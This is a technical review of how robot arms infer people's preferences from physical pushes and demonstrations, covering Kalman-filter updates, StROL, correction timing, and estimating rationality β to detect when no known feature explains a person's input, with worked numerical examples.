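With v = 1, h = 0.5 and r = 0.25, the gain is 1 for the first correction, 0.67 for the second and 0.5 for the third. The variance falls from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.33 and 0.25. So the robot learns quickly at first, and later corrections have less effect. If the table is so far from the path that no small correction affects its feature, h is 0, so the gain is also 0 and the robot's uncertainty about the table doesn't change. The full method uses matrices to update all the weights together and allows the person's preferences to drift a little between corrections.

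The filter's effect on the accidental −0.05 depends on the robot's prior uncertainty about each weight. If it starts out equally uncertain about height and the laptop, both gains are 1 and the weights become 0.20 and −0.05, the same as without the filter. If it is already fairly certain about the laptop, with a variance of 0.01, the gain for that weight is about 0.02 and the accident changes it by −0.001. So the filter protects weights that the robot has good reason to trust, but it can't detect that a first push was partly accidental.

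The robot can also use the variances to decide what to do next. While it is learning, it can choose the starting position or arrangement of objects that should reduce its uncertainty most. It can compute the new variances before the person gives a correction, so it does not need to know what they will do. Once nobody is there to correct it, the robot can plan cautiously. It considers its best estimate of the weights and the weights one standard deviation away in each direction, and plans for the least favourable of them. In the example, it would avoid crossing the table until somebody made clear that this was fine.

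Losey and O'Malley tested the filter on simulated people who moved only the worst waypoint of each trajectory towards where they wanted it. These biased corrections violated the filter's assumption about noise. The filter still learned faster and had less regret than the ordinary update, even though they set that update's step size at each correction to the filter's average gain. Choosing among 48 arrangements of the start, laptop and table helped most when the robot already knew one weight well and the other poorly, but a robot in the middle of a task can't move the laptop to make the next push more informative. No real people took part, and the robot updated its weights between attempts.

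### Reading several pushes together

A person sometimes knowingly makes one thing worse while correcting another, because they can't fix everything at once. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag between them towards a wet part of the table. The person can push only one arm at a time, so they move one away from the wet area, which squeezes the bag, and then move the other to restore the bag's shape. A robot that interprets each push separately will infer from the first that squeezing the bag is fine.

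Li and colleagues score the whole sequence instead. Each push bends the trajectory left by the push before it, so n pushes produce a series of trajectories ξ₁ to ξₙ. In cost form, the score of the sequence under a set of weights θ is

D(θ) = −Σ δⁿ⁻ᵗ θ · Φ(ξₜ) − γ Σ ‖uₜ‖²

where both sums run over the n pushes. The number δ makes earlier trajectories count for less, and γ sets the penalty for effort. Squeezing the bag for a moment costs something, but much less than leaving it squeezed. The effort term counts against weights under which some of the pushes would have been unnecessary.

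The robot then compares this score with D*(θ), the best score anyone could have achieved with n pushes if θ were correct. The likelihood of the sequence is roughly exp(D(θ) − D*(θ)). If the person's pushes score −3 and the best possible ones score −2, the likelihood is about 0.37. If the person could not have done better, it is 1. The comparison therefore accounts for the limits on what a person can correct with n pushes. Finding D* is slow because the program must search over both when and how to push. Li and colleagues therefore compute it in advance for a limited set of candidate weights, which leaves only D to compute during the task.

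Nine people corrected the pair of arms in five episodes each. The researchers told them which preferences to teach, and the robot had to pick the right weights from three candidates. It was right 82% of the time when it interpreted the sequence of pushes as a whole, 53% when it compared only the final trajectory with the original, and 31% when it treated the pushes as independent, which is no better than guessing. In a separate web study, 15 people steered simulated robots with arrow keys. The final trajectory was about as informative as the whole sequence with one robot, but much less informative with two. The advantage of using the whole sequence therefore seems to depend on each correction disturbing something else.

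### Changing the rule so that bad pushes do less harm

Learning can also go wrong because somebody pushes too hard. Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, describe a person who keeps overcorrecting an arm near a pitcher, so that the robot swings between avoiding the pitcher and approaching it and never settles. They treat the robot's weights as a system that moves a little with every push and ask when it moves closer to the person's true weights. If e is the true weights minus the current ones and Δθ is the update, the error shrinks when

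‖Δθ‖² < 2e · Δθ

Suppose the true weights are 0.5 for height and 0 for the laptop, and the robot starts with 0 for both, so its distance from the true weights is 0.5. The push in the worked example changes the weights to 0.20 and −0.05, which cuts the distance to about 0.30 even though it accidentally changes the laptop weight. A push five times as hard in the same direction would change them to 1.00 and −0.25, and the robot would end up further from the true weights than it started, at a distance of about 0.56.

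StROL (Stabilized and Robust Online Learning) adds a second term to the usual update so that more pushes satisfy this condition. A neural network computes the extra term. Before the robot is used with real people, the network trains on simulated people whose preferences come from a prior and whose pushes are ideal ones with noise added. The prior is a distribution over weights that the designer considers likely. For example, the designer might expect that people either want the arm to avoid the pitcher or don't care about it. Training adjusts the network so that the simulated pushes meet the condition by as wide a margin as possible. The extra term can never be larger than the original update, which prevents the network from overriding the person's correction.

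Mehta and colleagues compared StROL with the plain update, with learning one feature at a time, and with the method of Bobu and colleagues, which learns less from a push that fits none of the known features. StROL did best when the simulated people resembled those in training. As people became noisier and more biased, its advantage disappeared in a driving simulation but only shrank with a simulated robot arm. When the designer's prior was wrong, StROL did about as well as the older methods in both settings.

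Twelve people also taught a real arm to carry a cup around a plate and a pitcher. With StROL, they spent less time correcting the arm, and the learned path had lower regret than with either one-at-a-time learning or Bobu and colleagues' method. Some people using the older methods kept correcting for a long time without much success, and others gave up after a few pushes. These averages cover three tasks, and the designers had built the preferences for two of them into the prior, so a person with unusual wishes might fare worse. Mehta and colleagues warn that too strong an extra term could keep people from teaching weights that the prior makes unlikely.

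### When people decide to step in

A person watches the robot for some time before pushing it, and when they push is also evidence. Two studies from 2026 use data from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could take hold of the arm at any time. The robot sometimes aimed slightly off target or at a hole of the wrong colour. Participants believed it was learning from them, but it was following planned paths.

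In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tried to infer where the person wanted the shape to go. At the start of a correction, the robot knows where the person took hold of the gripper and which way they first moved it. Adding the time of the intervention improved the inference for corrections in the first 90% of the movement, but made it worse when the researchers included the very last corrections. Timing added nothing once the person had let go, because people usually released the gripper close to the target.

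The timing of a correction depends on more than the robot's mistakes. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), the study that collected the data, started from the expectation that people would trust a competent robot and assume that a failing attempt would eventually succeed. According to Wang and colleagues, the study found that people tended to step in earlier when the robot seemed more competent, and that some of those corrections were unnecessary.

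Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 of the corrections to learn a value function, which scores each robot state by how good it probably looks to the person. They trained the function on preference pairs, in which one state or stretch of movement should score higher than the other.

Pairs from after the intervention compare what the person did with what the robot had planned to do. Wang and Fitzgerald either compared the two movements as wholes or divided each into 30 points and compared those one by one. Pairs from before the intervention depend on a guess about how people judge a robot that is making a mistake. In one version, the score falls steadily until the person steps in, so each moment is better than the next. In another, it rises to a peak and then falls, and the program has to estimate when the peak occurred.

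The researchers tested the value functions in two ways. In goal inference, the program spread probability over a grid of possible targets, and the researchers measured how far the resulting distribution was from one centred on the correct target. In forecasting, the program predicted how many seconds would pass before the person intervened. Lower numbers are better in both columns. The results come from the runs Wang and Fitzgerald used to choose their settings.

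| Source of the preference pairs | Goal inference error (KL divergence) | Forecasting error (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| After: whole movements | 0.703 | 1.119 |
| After: point by point | 0.073 | 1.182 |
| Before: steady fall | 0.159 | 0.938 |
| Before: peak, then fall | 0.239 | 1.109 |

People's actions after stepping in were the best guide to the goal, and the moments beforehand were the best guide to when they would step in. The table shows results for neural networks. Value functions that were weighted sums of features, like the costs in the coffee example, were far worse at inferring the goal, with errors between 1.57 and 2.88.

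Wang and Fitzgerald then combined the point-by-point pairs with the steady-fall pairs. The combined model did well on both tests, including with people whose corrections it had not seen in training, but on neither test was it significantly better than the best model trained on a single source. They also shuffled the order of the scores leading up to each intervention. This made forecasts worse for five of the six models they compared, so the order does carry information.

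In the coffee example, this suggests how a robot could recognise the sideways drift as an accident. If the cup was rising just before the person pushed, while its distance from the laptop stayed the same, the person was probably correcting its height. Nobody has tested this on reward weights. The value functions were also trained using the correct target for each attempt, which a robot in a kitchen would not have. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the scores to control a robot, so it is unknown whether the scores would reduce the number of corrections people have to make.

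### When the right feature is not on the list

The four methods for learning weights help a robot decide which of its known features a person meant, but they all take the list of features as given. Losey and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their studies used only two or three features, all easy for people to understand. Losey and O'Malley assume that the person and the robot both know the features, and Mehta and colleagues provided every feature relevant to the task to the methods they compared.

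In the earlier example, a seated person pushes the hot coffee away from their chest, but none of the robot's features captures this preference. Suppose the push also happens to lower the height count by 0.01 and raise the laptop count by 0.08. With α = 1, a robot that learns one feature at a time leaves the height weight unchanged and sets the laptop weight to −0.08, so it still learns from the larger of the two accidental changes.

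With the numbers used earlier, the Kalman filter also sets the laptop weight to −0.08, and it reduces the variance from 1 to 0.5. The new variance doesn't depend on what the person did, so the robot can compute it in advance. The robot therefore becomes more certain about the laptop even though the push had nothing to do with it.

Li and colleagues' method can likewise favour one set of candidate weights even when no set explains the pushes. StROL's network has trained only on simulated people who care about the known features, so it will interpret the push as an imprecise attempt to teach one of those features. None of these four calculations checks whether any weighting of the known features explains the push well.

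## Testing whether any candidate reward fits (2018 to 2026)

A robot that only ranks the known weightings cannot detect when all of them fit badly. In 2018, Bobu and colleagues proposed estimating β together with θ so that the robot could also test whether any weighting fits. If no weighting of the known features explains what the person did, the estimate of β is low, which gives the robot a reason not to rely on its ranking.

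The 2018 paper dealt with pushes. In 2020, Bobu and colleagues extended the idea to demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through a complete trajectory. Demonstrations show the idea more clearly because the robot can analyse them afterwards, without the faster approximation that pushes require.

### A joint belief about θ and β

When the person can choose from thousands of trajectories, even the best of them may have a low probability under every weighting. A low probability is therefore not enough to show that no weighting explains the person's choice. A probability of 0.002 is 20 times what chance would give with 10,000 options, but only a fiftieth of it with ten. The robot needs to compare the probability with its value at β = 0, where the person picks at random. A weighting explains the trajectory only if some higher β makes the trajectory likelier than a random choice would.

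Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, had already used β this way to predict where people would walk. They treated β as a measure of how well the robot's model describes what a person is currently doing, whereas researchers had traditionally treated it as a measure of how rational the person is. In one example, a small quadcopter shares a room with someone who steps around spilled coffee while walking to a known goal. The quadcopter's model doesn't include the spill. With a fixed, high β, it would keep predicting that the person will head straight for the goal. If it updates β after every step, β soon falls, and its predictions become less certain and cover a wider range of movements. Since avoiding the spill is rational, the low β here shows only that the model describes the person's behavior poorly.

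Bobu and colleagues applied this to the robot's own objective. The robot keeps a joint belief b(θ, β), which gives a probability to every combination of weights and confidence. After a demonstration ξ, the belief becomes

b′(θ, β) = P(ξ | θ, β) b(θ, β) / Σ P(ξ | θ′, β′) b(θ′, β′)

where P(ξ | θ, β) is the Boltzmann formula and the sum runs over all the combinations. To find how likely a weighting is, the robot adds up its probabilities over every value of β. If all the probability has moved to β = 0, where every weighting makes the demonstration equally likely, the robot's belief about θ stays as it was. It then ignores the demonstration without needing a separate rule to do so.

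The β values are comparable only because every weight vector is scaled to length 1. Without this scaling, weights of (0, 1) with β = 5 could also be written as (0, 10) with β = 0.5, and a robot that distrusted any candidate with β below 1 would treat the same candidate differently depending on how it was written. The size of β still depends on the units of the features, and Bobu and colleagues suggest testing a few simulated trajectories before choosing the cutoff for a low β.

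### Three trajectories and two candidates

Suppose a robot can carry the cup along only three trajectories, with these invented costs.

| Trajectory | Height cost | Laptop cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 |

The robot considers two candidate weightings, "height only" and "laptop only", and starts by treating them as equally likely. The person shows it C. This is an odd choice for someone who cares about either feature, because B is just as high and stays further from the laptop. Perhaps C keeps the coffee furthest from the person's body, which neither feature measures.

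With β fixed at 5, "laptop only" gives C a probability of e^−2.5 / (e^−5 + 1 + e^−2.5), or 7.5%, and "height only" gives it 0.7%. Both are far below the 33% from a random choice. But Bayes' rule uses only the ratio between them, so the robot assigns "laptop only" a probability of 92%. If the person shows C again, that probability rises to 99%.

Now let β be either 0 or 5, again equally likely at first, so the robot starts with a probability of 25% for each of the four combinations.

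| Combination | Probability of C | Belief after C |
|---|---|---|
| Height only, β = 0 | 33.3% | 44.5% |
| Laptop only, β = 0 | 33.3% | 44.5% |
| Height only, β = 5 | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Laptop only, β = 5 | 7.5% | 10.1% |

"Laptop only" now reaches just 55%, and β = 0 reaches 89%. A second C lowers "laptop only" back to 51% and raises β = 0 to 97%, so repeating the demonstration makes this robot more doubtful.

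Allowing for β = 0 slows learning from good demonstrations. If the person shows B, the best trajectory under "laptop only", a robot with β fixed at 5 assigns "laptop only" a probability of 99% after one demonstration. A robot that also allows for β = 0 assigns it 79% after one demonstration of B, 90% after two and 96% after three.

Values of β between 0 and 5 would not make C fit any better. For a given weighting, a β above 0 makes a trajectory more likely than chance only if its cost is below the average of the alternatives, and C's laptop cost of 0.5 is the average of the three. The result depends on which alternatives the robot considers. If the list also contained several trajectories that pass straight over the laptop, C's cost would be below average and a moderate β would fit it.

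A real arm has too many possible trajectories and feature weightings to enumerate, so Bobu and colleagues used samples. They paired 19 weightings of the efficiency, table and laptop features with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, giving 171 combinations. To get the alternative trajectories for the Boltzmann formula, they drew 1,500 random weightings and had a planner find a good trajectory for each. They acknowledge that they cannot justify this choice theoretically, although it worked well in practice.

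### What to do when confidence is low

To test for low confidence, the robot finds the most likely β for each weighting. If all of these values are below a threshold, no weighting explains the input. In the example, the most likely β after C is 0 for both candidates, so C fails the test at any threshold between 0 and 5. Bobu and colleagues describe several responses, and the best one depends on what the robot is doing.

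If the robot and the person are working together, for example moving an object between them, the robot can stop and ask what the person meant. The person is there to answer, and a wrong guess would affect them at once. If the robot is doing its own task near someone who only touches it occasionally, it can ignore the input and carry on. This prevents unintended learning, but if the person wanted the coffee kept away from their chest, the robot doesn't learn to do that.

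The robot can also choose the plan with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the candidates and weighted by their probabilities, without making a yes-or-no decision. This suits a robot that has to keep moving and has nobody to ask. After the person shows C, the expected cost is 0.45 for B and 0.55 for A, so even a small reason to prefer A, such as a shorter path, could outweigh the demonstration. With β fixed at 5, the expected cost would be 0.08 for B and 0.92 for A. In principle, a planner could treat θ and β as the hidden parts of a POMDP, but that would again be too slow.

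Another version multiplies each candidate's cost by β before averaging, so that the robot prioritises the parts of the task it is surest about. In the three-trajectory example, this removes both combinations with β = 0. The remaining two are still weighted 92 to 8 in favour of "laptop only", as they were when β was fixed, but their total weight is about a ninth of what it would be if the robot were certain that β was 5. This version therefore makes sense only when the objective also contains something the robot is sure about, such as efficiency, which can outweigh the doubtful part.

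When the person is steering the arm, the robot can hand back control. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) studied a robot that guesses which goal a person is steering towards and helps them reach it. The robot estimates β for every goal it knows and picks the most likely goal. The person's share of control is then 1/β, or all of it if β is below 1. With β = 4, for example, the person's commands count for a quarter and the robot's for three quarters.

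In one test, the arm moved along an ideal path to a goal outside the robot's set of known goals. The robot's belief in one of the known goals quickly rose to 1, so a robot that relied on this belief would have taken over completely and gone to the wrong place. But β stayed low for every known goal, which left the person in full control.

Eleven people then steered a simulated arm with a keyboard. On tasks the robot didn't know, they made smaller errors and needed fewer key presses with this method than with an older one, in which the robot helped more as the arm approached a known goal. When the goal was known, the two methods did about equally well. After detecting an unknown task, the robot could also ask for demonstrations and learn from them how to help next time.

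### Twelve people's demonstrations

Bobu and colleagues tested the joint estimate on demonstrations from 12 people. Participants guided a JACO arm, which held a cup of coffee, from the upper shelf of a cupboard, across a laptop, to just above the table. They practised first, and the researchers told them what to prioritise. The robot always had the efficiency, table and laptop features. The researchers computed its belief afterwards, from single demonstrations and from all 12 together.

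| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | After one demonstration | After all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | High β for the right weighting in 10 of 12 cases | Right weighting, somewhat lower β |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low β, no weighting stands out | Still more probability on the lowest β |
| Keep the cup away from their body, from a different starting position | No | High β for "avoid the laptop" in some cases, low β in others | Low β, "avoid the laptop" slightly ahead |
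| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Several weightings favoured, no clear winner | Right weighting, fairly high β |

The method worked as intended when people avoided the laptop. Two participants brought the cup too close to it, which lowered the most likely β from 100 for one of the good demonstrations to about 1 for all 12 together, but the robot still identified the right weighting. It also detected that it could not explain demonstrations in which people kept the cup away from their bodies, as long as these began from the original position.

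From the new starting position, some of the paths that kept the coffee away from the person also kept it well clear of the laptop. "Avoid the laptop" explained these paths well, so the robot became confident about something nobody had meant to teach. Bobu and colleagues describe the two features as correlated and consider the outcome reasonable, because the robot can still do the original task using the other feature. However, it can no longer do so once someone puts the laptop away.

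Other participants took the shortest path around their own bodies and ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations produced low β. This variety kept the robot's confidence low when it considered all 12 together. If every path had also happened to avoid the laptop, more demonstrations would have increased the robot's confidence in its mistake.

The table feature had the opposite problem, false doubt. The robot adds up the cup's distance from the table at every step, so the ideal demonstration lowers the cup immediately and then keeps it just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, which is smoother and more natural, but so far from the ideal that a single demonstration could look like poor evidence for a feature the robot knew. More demonstrations solved this problem because they all pointed towards the same feature.

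No threshold for β can prevent both errors, because a higher threshold catches more cases of false confidence but also makes the robot doubt more people who are demonstrating a known feature imperfectly. The study is too small to show how often either error would happen. Bobu and colleagues judged these cases by inspecting the robot's beliefs. They also asked participants to prioritise one feature at a time, whereas people at home usually care about several things at once.

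### When there is always a candidate that fits

Bobu and colleagues regard false confidence as perhaps the biggest limitation of their method, and it gets worse as the hypothesis space grows. Suppose the robot with three trajectories considers a third candidate whose weights, −0.8 for height and −0.6 for the laptop, also have length 1. These weights favor holding the cup high up and near the laptop, and C has the lowest cost, at −1.1, compared with −0.8 for B and −0.6 for A. With β = 5, the probability of C is 77%, well above chance. C therefore passes the confidence test, and the robot's leading explanation is that the person likes the cup high up and near the laptop.

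The extra candidate lets the robot represent more preferences but makes it harder to detect that the right one is missing. (The 19 weightings in the demonstration study had no negative numbers, which excluded strange preferences of this kind.) A neural network with thousands of adjustable weights could probably fit almost any single demonstration.

More varied demonstrations can expose the mistake. Suppose the person moves to another chair and shows A to keep the coffee away from their body. With β = 5, the new candidate gives A a probability of only 6%, and none of the three candidates explains C and A together better than chance does. The probability of β = 0 rises from 54% after C alone to 86%. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen in general, because each input may fit some hypothesis but eventually no hypothesis will fit them all. However, the robot needs many different demonstrations,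 and one of its candidates already seems to explain the first. Bobu and colleagues leave open how the robot should ask for more varied ones.

### When the model of the person is wrong

A low β can also mean that the robot has the right features but the wrong model of how people behave. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell these cases apart. In an example from Zurek and colleagues, someone who steers very erratically towards a known goal may look like someone heading for a new one. The robot would then ask for a new goal or feature when the person needed more help with the old one.

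This is hard in general because behaviour alone does not reveal both what someone wants and how they plan, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A person who moves coffee over a laptop may not care about the laptop, or may care but plan badly. Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because the true explanation may be no simpler than others that would lead to high regret. The robot therefore needs assumptions about people that it cannot learn from watching them.

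A wrong model of the person can also make a robot confident in the wrong reward. The 2021 paper *Human irrationality* describes a simulated person who looks at most four steps ahead and goes to a poor reward because it is the only one they can see. A robot that assumes the Boltzmann model with β = 10 concludes that this reward is nearly as good as a better one further away. Estimating β would not reveal the error, because the behaviour would be rational for someone with the preferences the robot inferred. In the paper's simulations, using the wrong model of the person did far more harm than irrationality did when the robot had the right model.

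The robot may also be wrong about the person's options. Someone might carry the cup high above the table only because they cannot bend the arm any further, while the robot assumes a lower path was available. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that in the most extreme case, the robot takes the person's choice to be the worst possible one for their true preferences, and so learns nearly the opposite of what they want.

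It is less clear how accurate the robot's model of the person needs to be. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, constructed small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they also showed that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so a more accurate model lowers the upper bound on the reward error.

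Another approach uses no probabilistic model of the person. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) sets a limit, ε, on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best, and keeps every reward under which the behaviour stays within that limit. In the three-trajectory example, C falls short of the best trajectory by 0.5 under "laptop only" and by 1 under "height only". With ε = 0.3, the method rejects both of these candidates, so the robot could detect that something is wrong. With ε = 0.5, it keeps "laptop only" and the robot detects nothing. Someone therefore still has to decide how far short of the best the person may fall.

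### A separate β for each feature

A single β treats a person as equally careful about everything. When Bobu and colleagues analysed pushes, they had already estimated β separately for each feature, because people often change several by accident. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, make this part of the model of how people demonstrate. In cost form, it is

P(ξ | θ, β) ∝ exp(−Σ βᵢθᵢΦᵢ(ξ))

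where the sum runs over the features and βᵢ describes how consistently the person attends to feature i. Someone who concentrates on keeping the cup upright may forget about the laptop, which makes the laptop's β close to 0. Someone who does not care about the laptop has a weight θ close to 0 for it instead. The formula contains only the product of the two numbers, so inattention and indifference produce the same demonstrations. The robot has to ask.

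To decide what to ask about, it measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. Suppose someone keeps the cup 19, 20 and 21 centimetres from the laptop in three demonstrations. The variance is 1, so they were probably controlling the distance. If the distances are 5, 20 and 35 centimetres, the average is the same but the variance is 225, so they probably weren't controlling it.

Some features naturally vary more than others. Merker and colleagues therefore simulated people who attended to every possible combination of features, and recorded how much each feature varied when the simulated person attended to it and when they did not. The robot compares the variances it measures for a real person with these records and picks the most likely set of neglected features. Irrelevant features, such as the distance to a fork, also vary a lot, like neglected ones, so if the feature list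 may contain any, a language model removes them first.

The robot then names the neglected feature, for example by saying it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. If the person now controls the distance, the earlier variation came from inattention. If they still let it vary, they probably don't care about it. When the robot learns from all the demonstrations together, it uses a high β for the laptop in the new ones and a low β in the old ones, and does the reverse for the other features.

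Merker and colleagues first tested this on a simulated arm that carried coffee across a cluttered table. Four features mattered: the distances from a laptop, the table and a person, and how upright the cup was. A simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of these features, then up to five more that addressed the robot's questions. The robot generally learned faster than robots that asked about random features, and came close to one that was told exactly which features the person had neglected. Its advantage depended on which features were neglected. When the person had neglected only the table, the robot did well from the start, because paths that were good in the other three respects also tended to stay low. The method still matched or beat random questions after the researchers added four irrelevant objects. The simulated people in these tests completely ignored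 every feature the robot had not named, whereas real people might only pay less attention to them.

Twelve people then taught a real Franka arm to carry a mug. The robot asked for demonstrations in three ways: with no guidance, after showing how it would carry the mug, or after naming the feature it was unsure about. The researchers measured how the new demonstrations changed the quality of the robot's preferred trajectories, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst and best trajectories.

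| Request | Average change in quality |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Robot shows its own attempt | −0.016 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 |
| Robot names the feature, but learns without separate β values | −0.017 |

Naming the feature was significantly better than the other two requests, but the improvement was small and depended on the separate β values. When the researchers used separate values for all three requests, the differences were no longer significant. But a robot that had not named a feature would have no good reason to use those values, because it could not know what the person was attending to. The question therefore seems to help mainly by letting the robot know how to interpret the answer. There is weaker evidence that people gave better demonstrations.

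Most participants reported emphasising the feature named in the robot's question, while those who had watched the robot's own attempt often misidentified the problem. But the question was ambiguous. Some participants took uncertainty about the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance, while others moved the mug as far away as they could. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce the workload. Five people preferred the question, five preferred to see the robot's attempt, and two preferred no guidance.

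The robot in this study always named the right feature, so mistakes in detecting neglect could not affect the results. The researchers also told participants that all four features mattered, so nobody had a reason to be indifferent. The study therefore shows how people respond when a robot points out a feature they have neglected, but it doesn't test whether the robot's question can separate neglect from indifference.

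### Comparisons instead of more demonstrations

Asking for another demonstration gives more work to someone who has already found the task hard. A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026), instead had the robot show people two trajectories and ask which they preferred. Before asking, the robot keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the features the person taught well, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and moves the weights of irrelevant features towards 0. It then chooses the pair of trajectories from which it expects to learn most. These usually differ in the neglected features, because the robot is now most uncertain about those.

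In simulation, editing the belief gave results 13.0% better than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% better after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of task and neglected features. The largest advantage in any combination was 30.8%, after four questions. In a study with 12 people, editing the belief and telling people which feature to focus on each improved the learned reward, and the two worked best together. Participants rated physical demand at 3.8 out of 100, compared with 31.7 for the people who guided the Franka arm in the earlier study. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the two groups.

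When a question asks someone to compare two trajectories only by their distance from the laptop, the robot can't learn from the answer how much that distance matters compared with spilling the coffee. In simulations with one neglected feature, the robot's results improved over the first few focused questions and then got worse. One participant was unsure how to balance the named feature against the others. Also, if the robot wrongly decides that someone neglected the table, it discards what it had correctly learned about height and has to learn it again.

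Both methods assume that the robot already has features for everything the person cares about. Suppose a robot has only the efficiency, table and laptop features, and people demonstrate how to keep coffee away from their bodies. The coffee's distance from the laptop may vary widely with where they sit, so the robot may conclude that they neglected the laptop and ask about that. It cannot ask about the distance from their bodies until somebody teaches it that feature.

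## Estimating in real time how well a push is explained (2018 to 2020)

The joint belief over θ and β takes too long to compute for a push, because the robot must respond while the arm is still moving. Bobu and colleagues wanted the robot to measure the force, update the weights and replan 60 times a second, which leaves about 17 milliseconds for each cycle.

The robot can't plan the alternatives to a push beforehand, as it could for demonstrations. The alternatives are all the other pushes the person could have made, and each would bend the robot's current plan into a different trajectory. A push on a seven-jointed arm has seven components, so even ten values per joint would give ten million alternatives. The robot would also have to recompute them after every update, because the update changes the plan that the next push will bend.

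In 2018, Bobu and colleagues published a shortcut for estimating β for a push without considering any particular weights. Their 2020 paper derives it more fully.

### The easiest push with the same effect

The shortcut relies on people avoiding unnecessary effort. Someone who only wants the cup lower will press it straight down. If they push mostly sideways and the cup happens to drop a little, height was probably not what they cared about, because they used a lot of force that was not needed to lower it.

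The full model for pushes adds this effort to the Boltzmann formula:

P(u | x_R; θ, β) = exp(−β[θ · Φ(x_D) + λ‖u‖²]) / ∫ exp(−β[θ · Φ(x̄_D) + λ‖ū‖²]) dū

Here u is the person's push, x_D is the trajectory it produces by deforming the planned trajectory x_R, and λ sets how much people mind effort. The integral runs over every alternative push ū, and x̄_D is the trajectory ū would have produced.

Bobu and colleagues then assume that people decide in two steps. They choose the feature counts they want, and afterwards they choose a push that produces those counts. The robot therefore only has to compare u with other pushes that would have changed its known features by the same amount. All of these have the same value of θ · Φ, so that term cancels, leaving

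P(u | Φ(x_D), β) = exp(−βλ‖u‖²) / ∫ exp(−βλ‖ū‖²) dū

where the integral now covers only the equivalent pushes. The weights have disappeared, so their scale no longer matters.

The remaining integral is still awkward, because the equivalent pushes form a curved surface inside the space of all pushes. Bobu and colleagues let it run over every push again but add a heavy penalty for changing the features by a different amount. They then apply Laplace's method around the best push under this penalty. That push is u*, the smallest one that has the same effect on the known features:

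minimise ‖u*‖² subject to Φ(x_R + μA⁻¹u*) = Φ(x_D)

The approximation gives

P(u | Φ(x_D), β) ≈ c β^(k/2) exp(−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of components in a push and c does not depend on β. To find the β that makes the push most likely, take the logarithm and set its derivative to zero:

k/(2β) − λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) = 0

The solution is the estimate

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

The difference in the denominator is the wasted effort. It can't be negative, because u* is the smallest push that achieves the same result. The less effort the person wastes, the higher β̂ is.

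On the real arm, the robot finds u* with a general-purpose numerical optimiser. Bobu and colleagues report that the optimiser can fail if it starts from a bad guess, but gives reasonable answers when it starts from a push that violates the constraint, such as no push at all.

### Two pushes that lower the cup equally

Suppose the robot can move the cup only in a vertical plane, and height is its only known feature. A push has two components, sideways and vertical, so k = 2. Let λ = 1. One person pushes with (0.2, −2), almost straight down, and another with (4, −2), mostly sideways. Both lower the cup by the same amount, and the smallest push that would do so is (0, −2), straight down.

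| Push u | Smallest equivalent push u* | ‖u‖² | ‖u*‖² | Wasted effort | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, −2) | (0, −2) | 4.04 | 4 | 0.04 | 25 |
| (4, −2) | (0, −2) | 20 | 4 | 16 | 0.0625 |

The 2017 rule would learn the same thing from both pushes because it uses only the change in the height count, but the estimates of β differ by a factor of 400. The second person may have been moving the cup away from their chest, and the estimator detects the sideways force even though the robot has no feature for distance from a person.

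An exact calculation would halve both values of β̂, because the pushes that lower the cup by a given amount form a line, which has one dimension, while the formula uses k = 2. The factor of two makes no difference in practice, because the robot only compares β̂ with other values computed the same way.

A more serious weakness is that the formula measures the total amount of wasted effort rather than the share of the push that is wasted. A hard downward push of (4, −20) is only about 11 degrees off vertical, yet it wastes 16 units, as the sideways push does, and gets the same β̂ of 0.0625. Pushing twice as hard in the same direction cuts β̂ to a quarter. A strong or annoyed person may therefore appear to want something the robot has no feature for.

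At the other extreme, a perfectly straight push involves no wasted effort, so β̂ is infinite. Bobu and colleagues note that a prior on β is often appropriate. Zurek and colleagues used a similar estimate for a person steering a robot arm and chose a prior that adds a constant to the denominator, which keeps β̂ finite.

### One estimate for each feature

Suppose the robot also has a feature for the cup's horizontal distance from the laptop. If u* has to reproduce the changes in both features, the only push in the plane that qualifies is the one the person made. The wasted effort is then always zero, so every push looks perfectly explained. The problem of rich hypothesis spaces therefore recurs here with only two features.

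Bobu and colleagues avoid this problem by computing a separate β̂ for each feature. For the push (0.2, −2), the smallest push with the same effect on height is (0, −2), so β̂ for height is 25, as before. The smallest push with the same effect on the laptop distance is (0.2, 0). The downward force isn't needed for that effect, so β̂ for the laptop distance is only 0.25. The robot can therefore learn about height from this push while mostly ignoring the sideways drift. The one-feature-at-a-time rule was meant to do the same.

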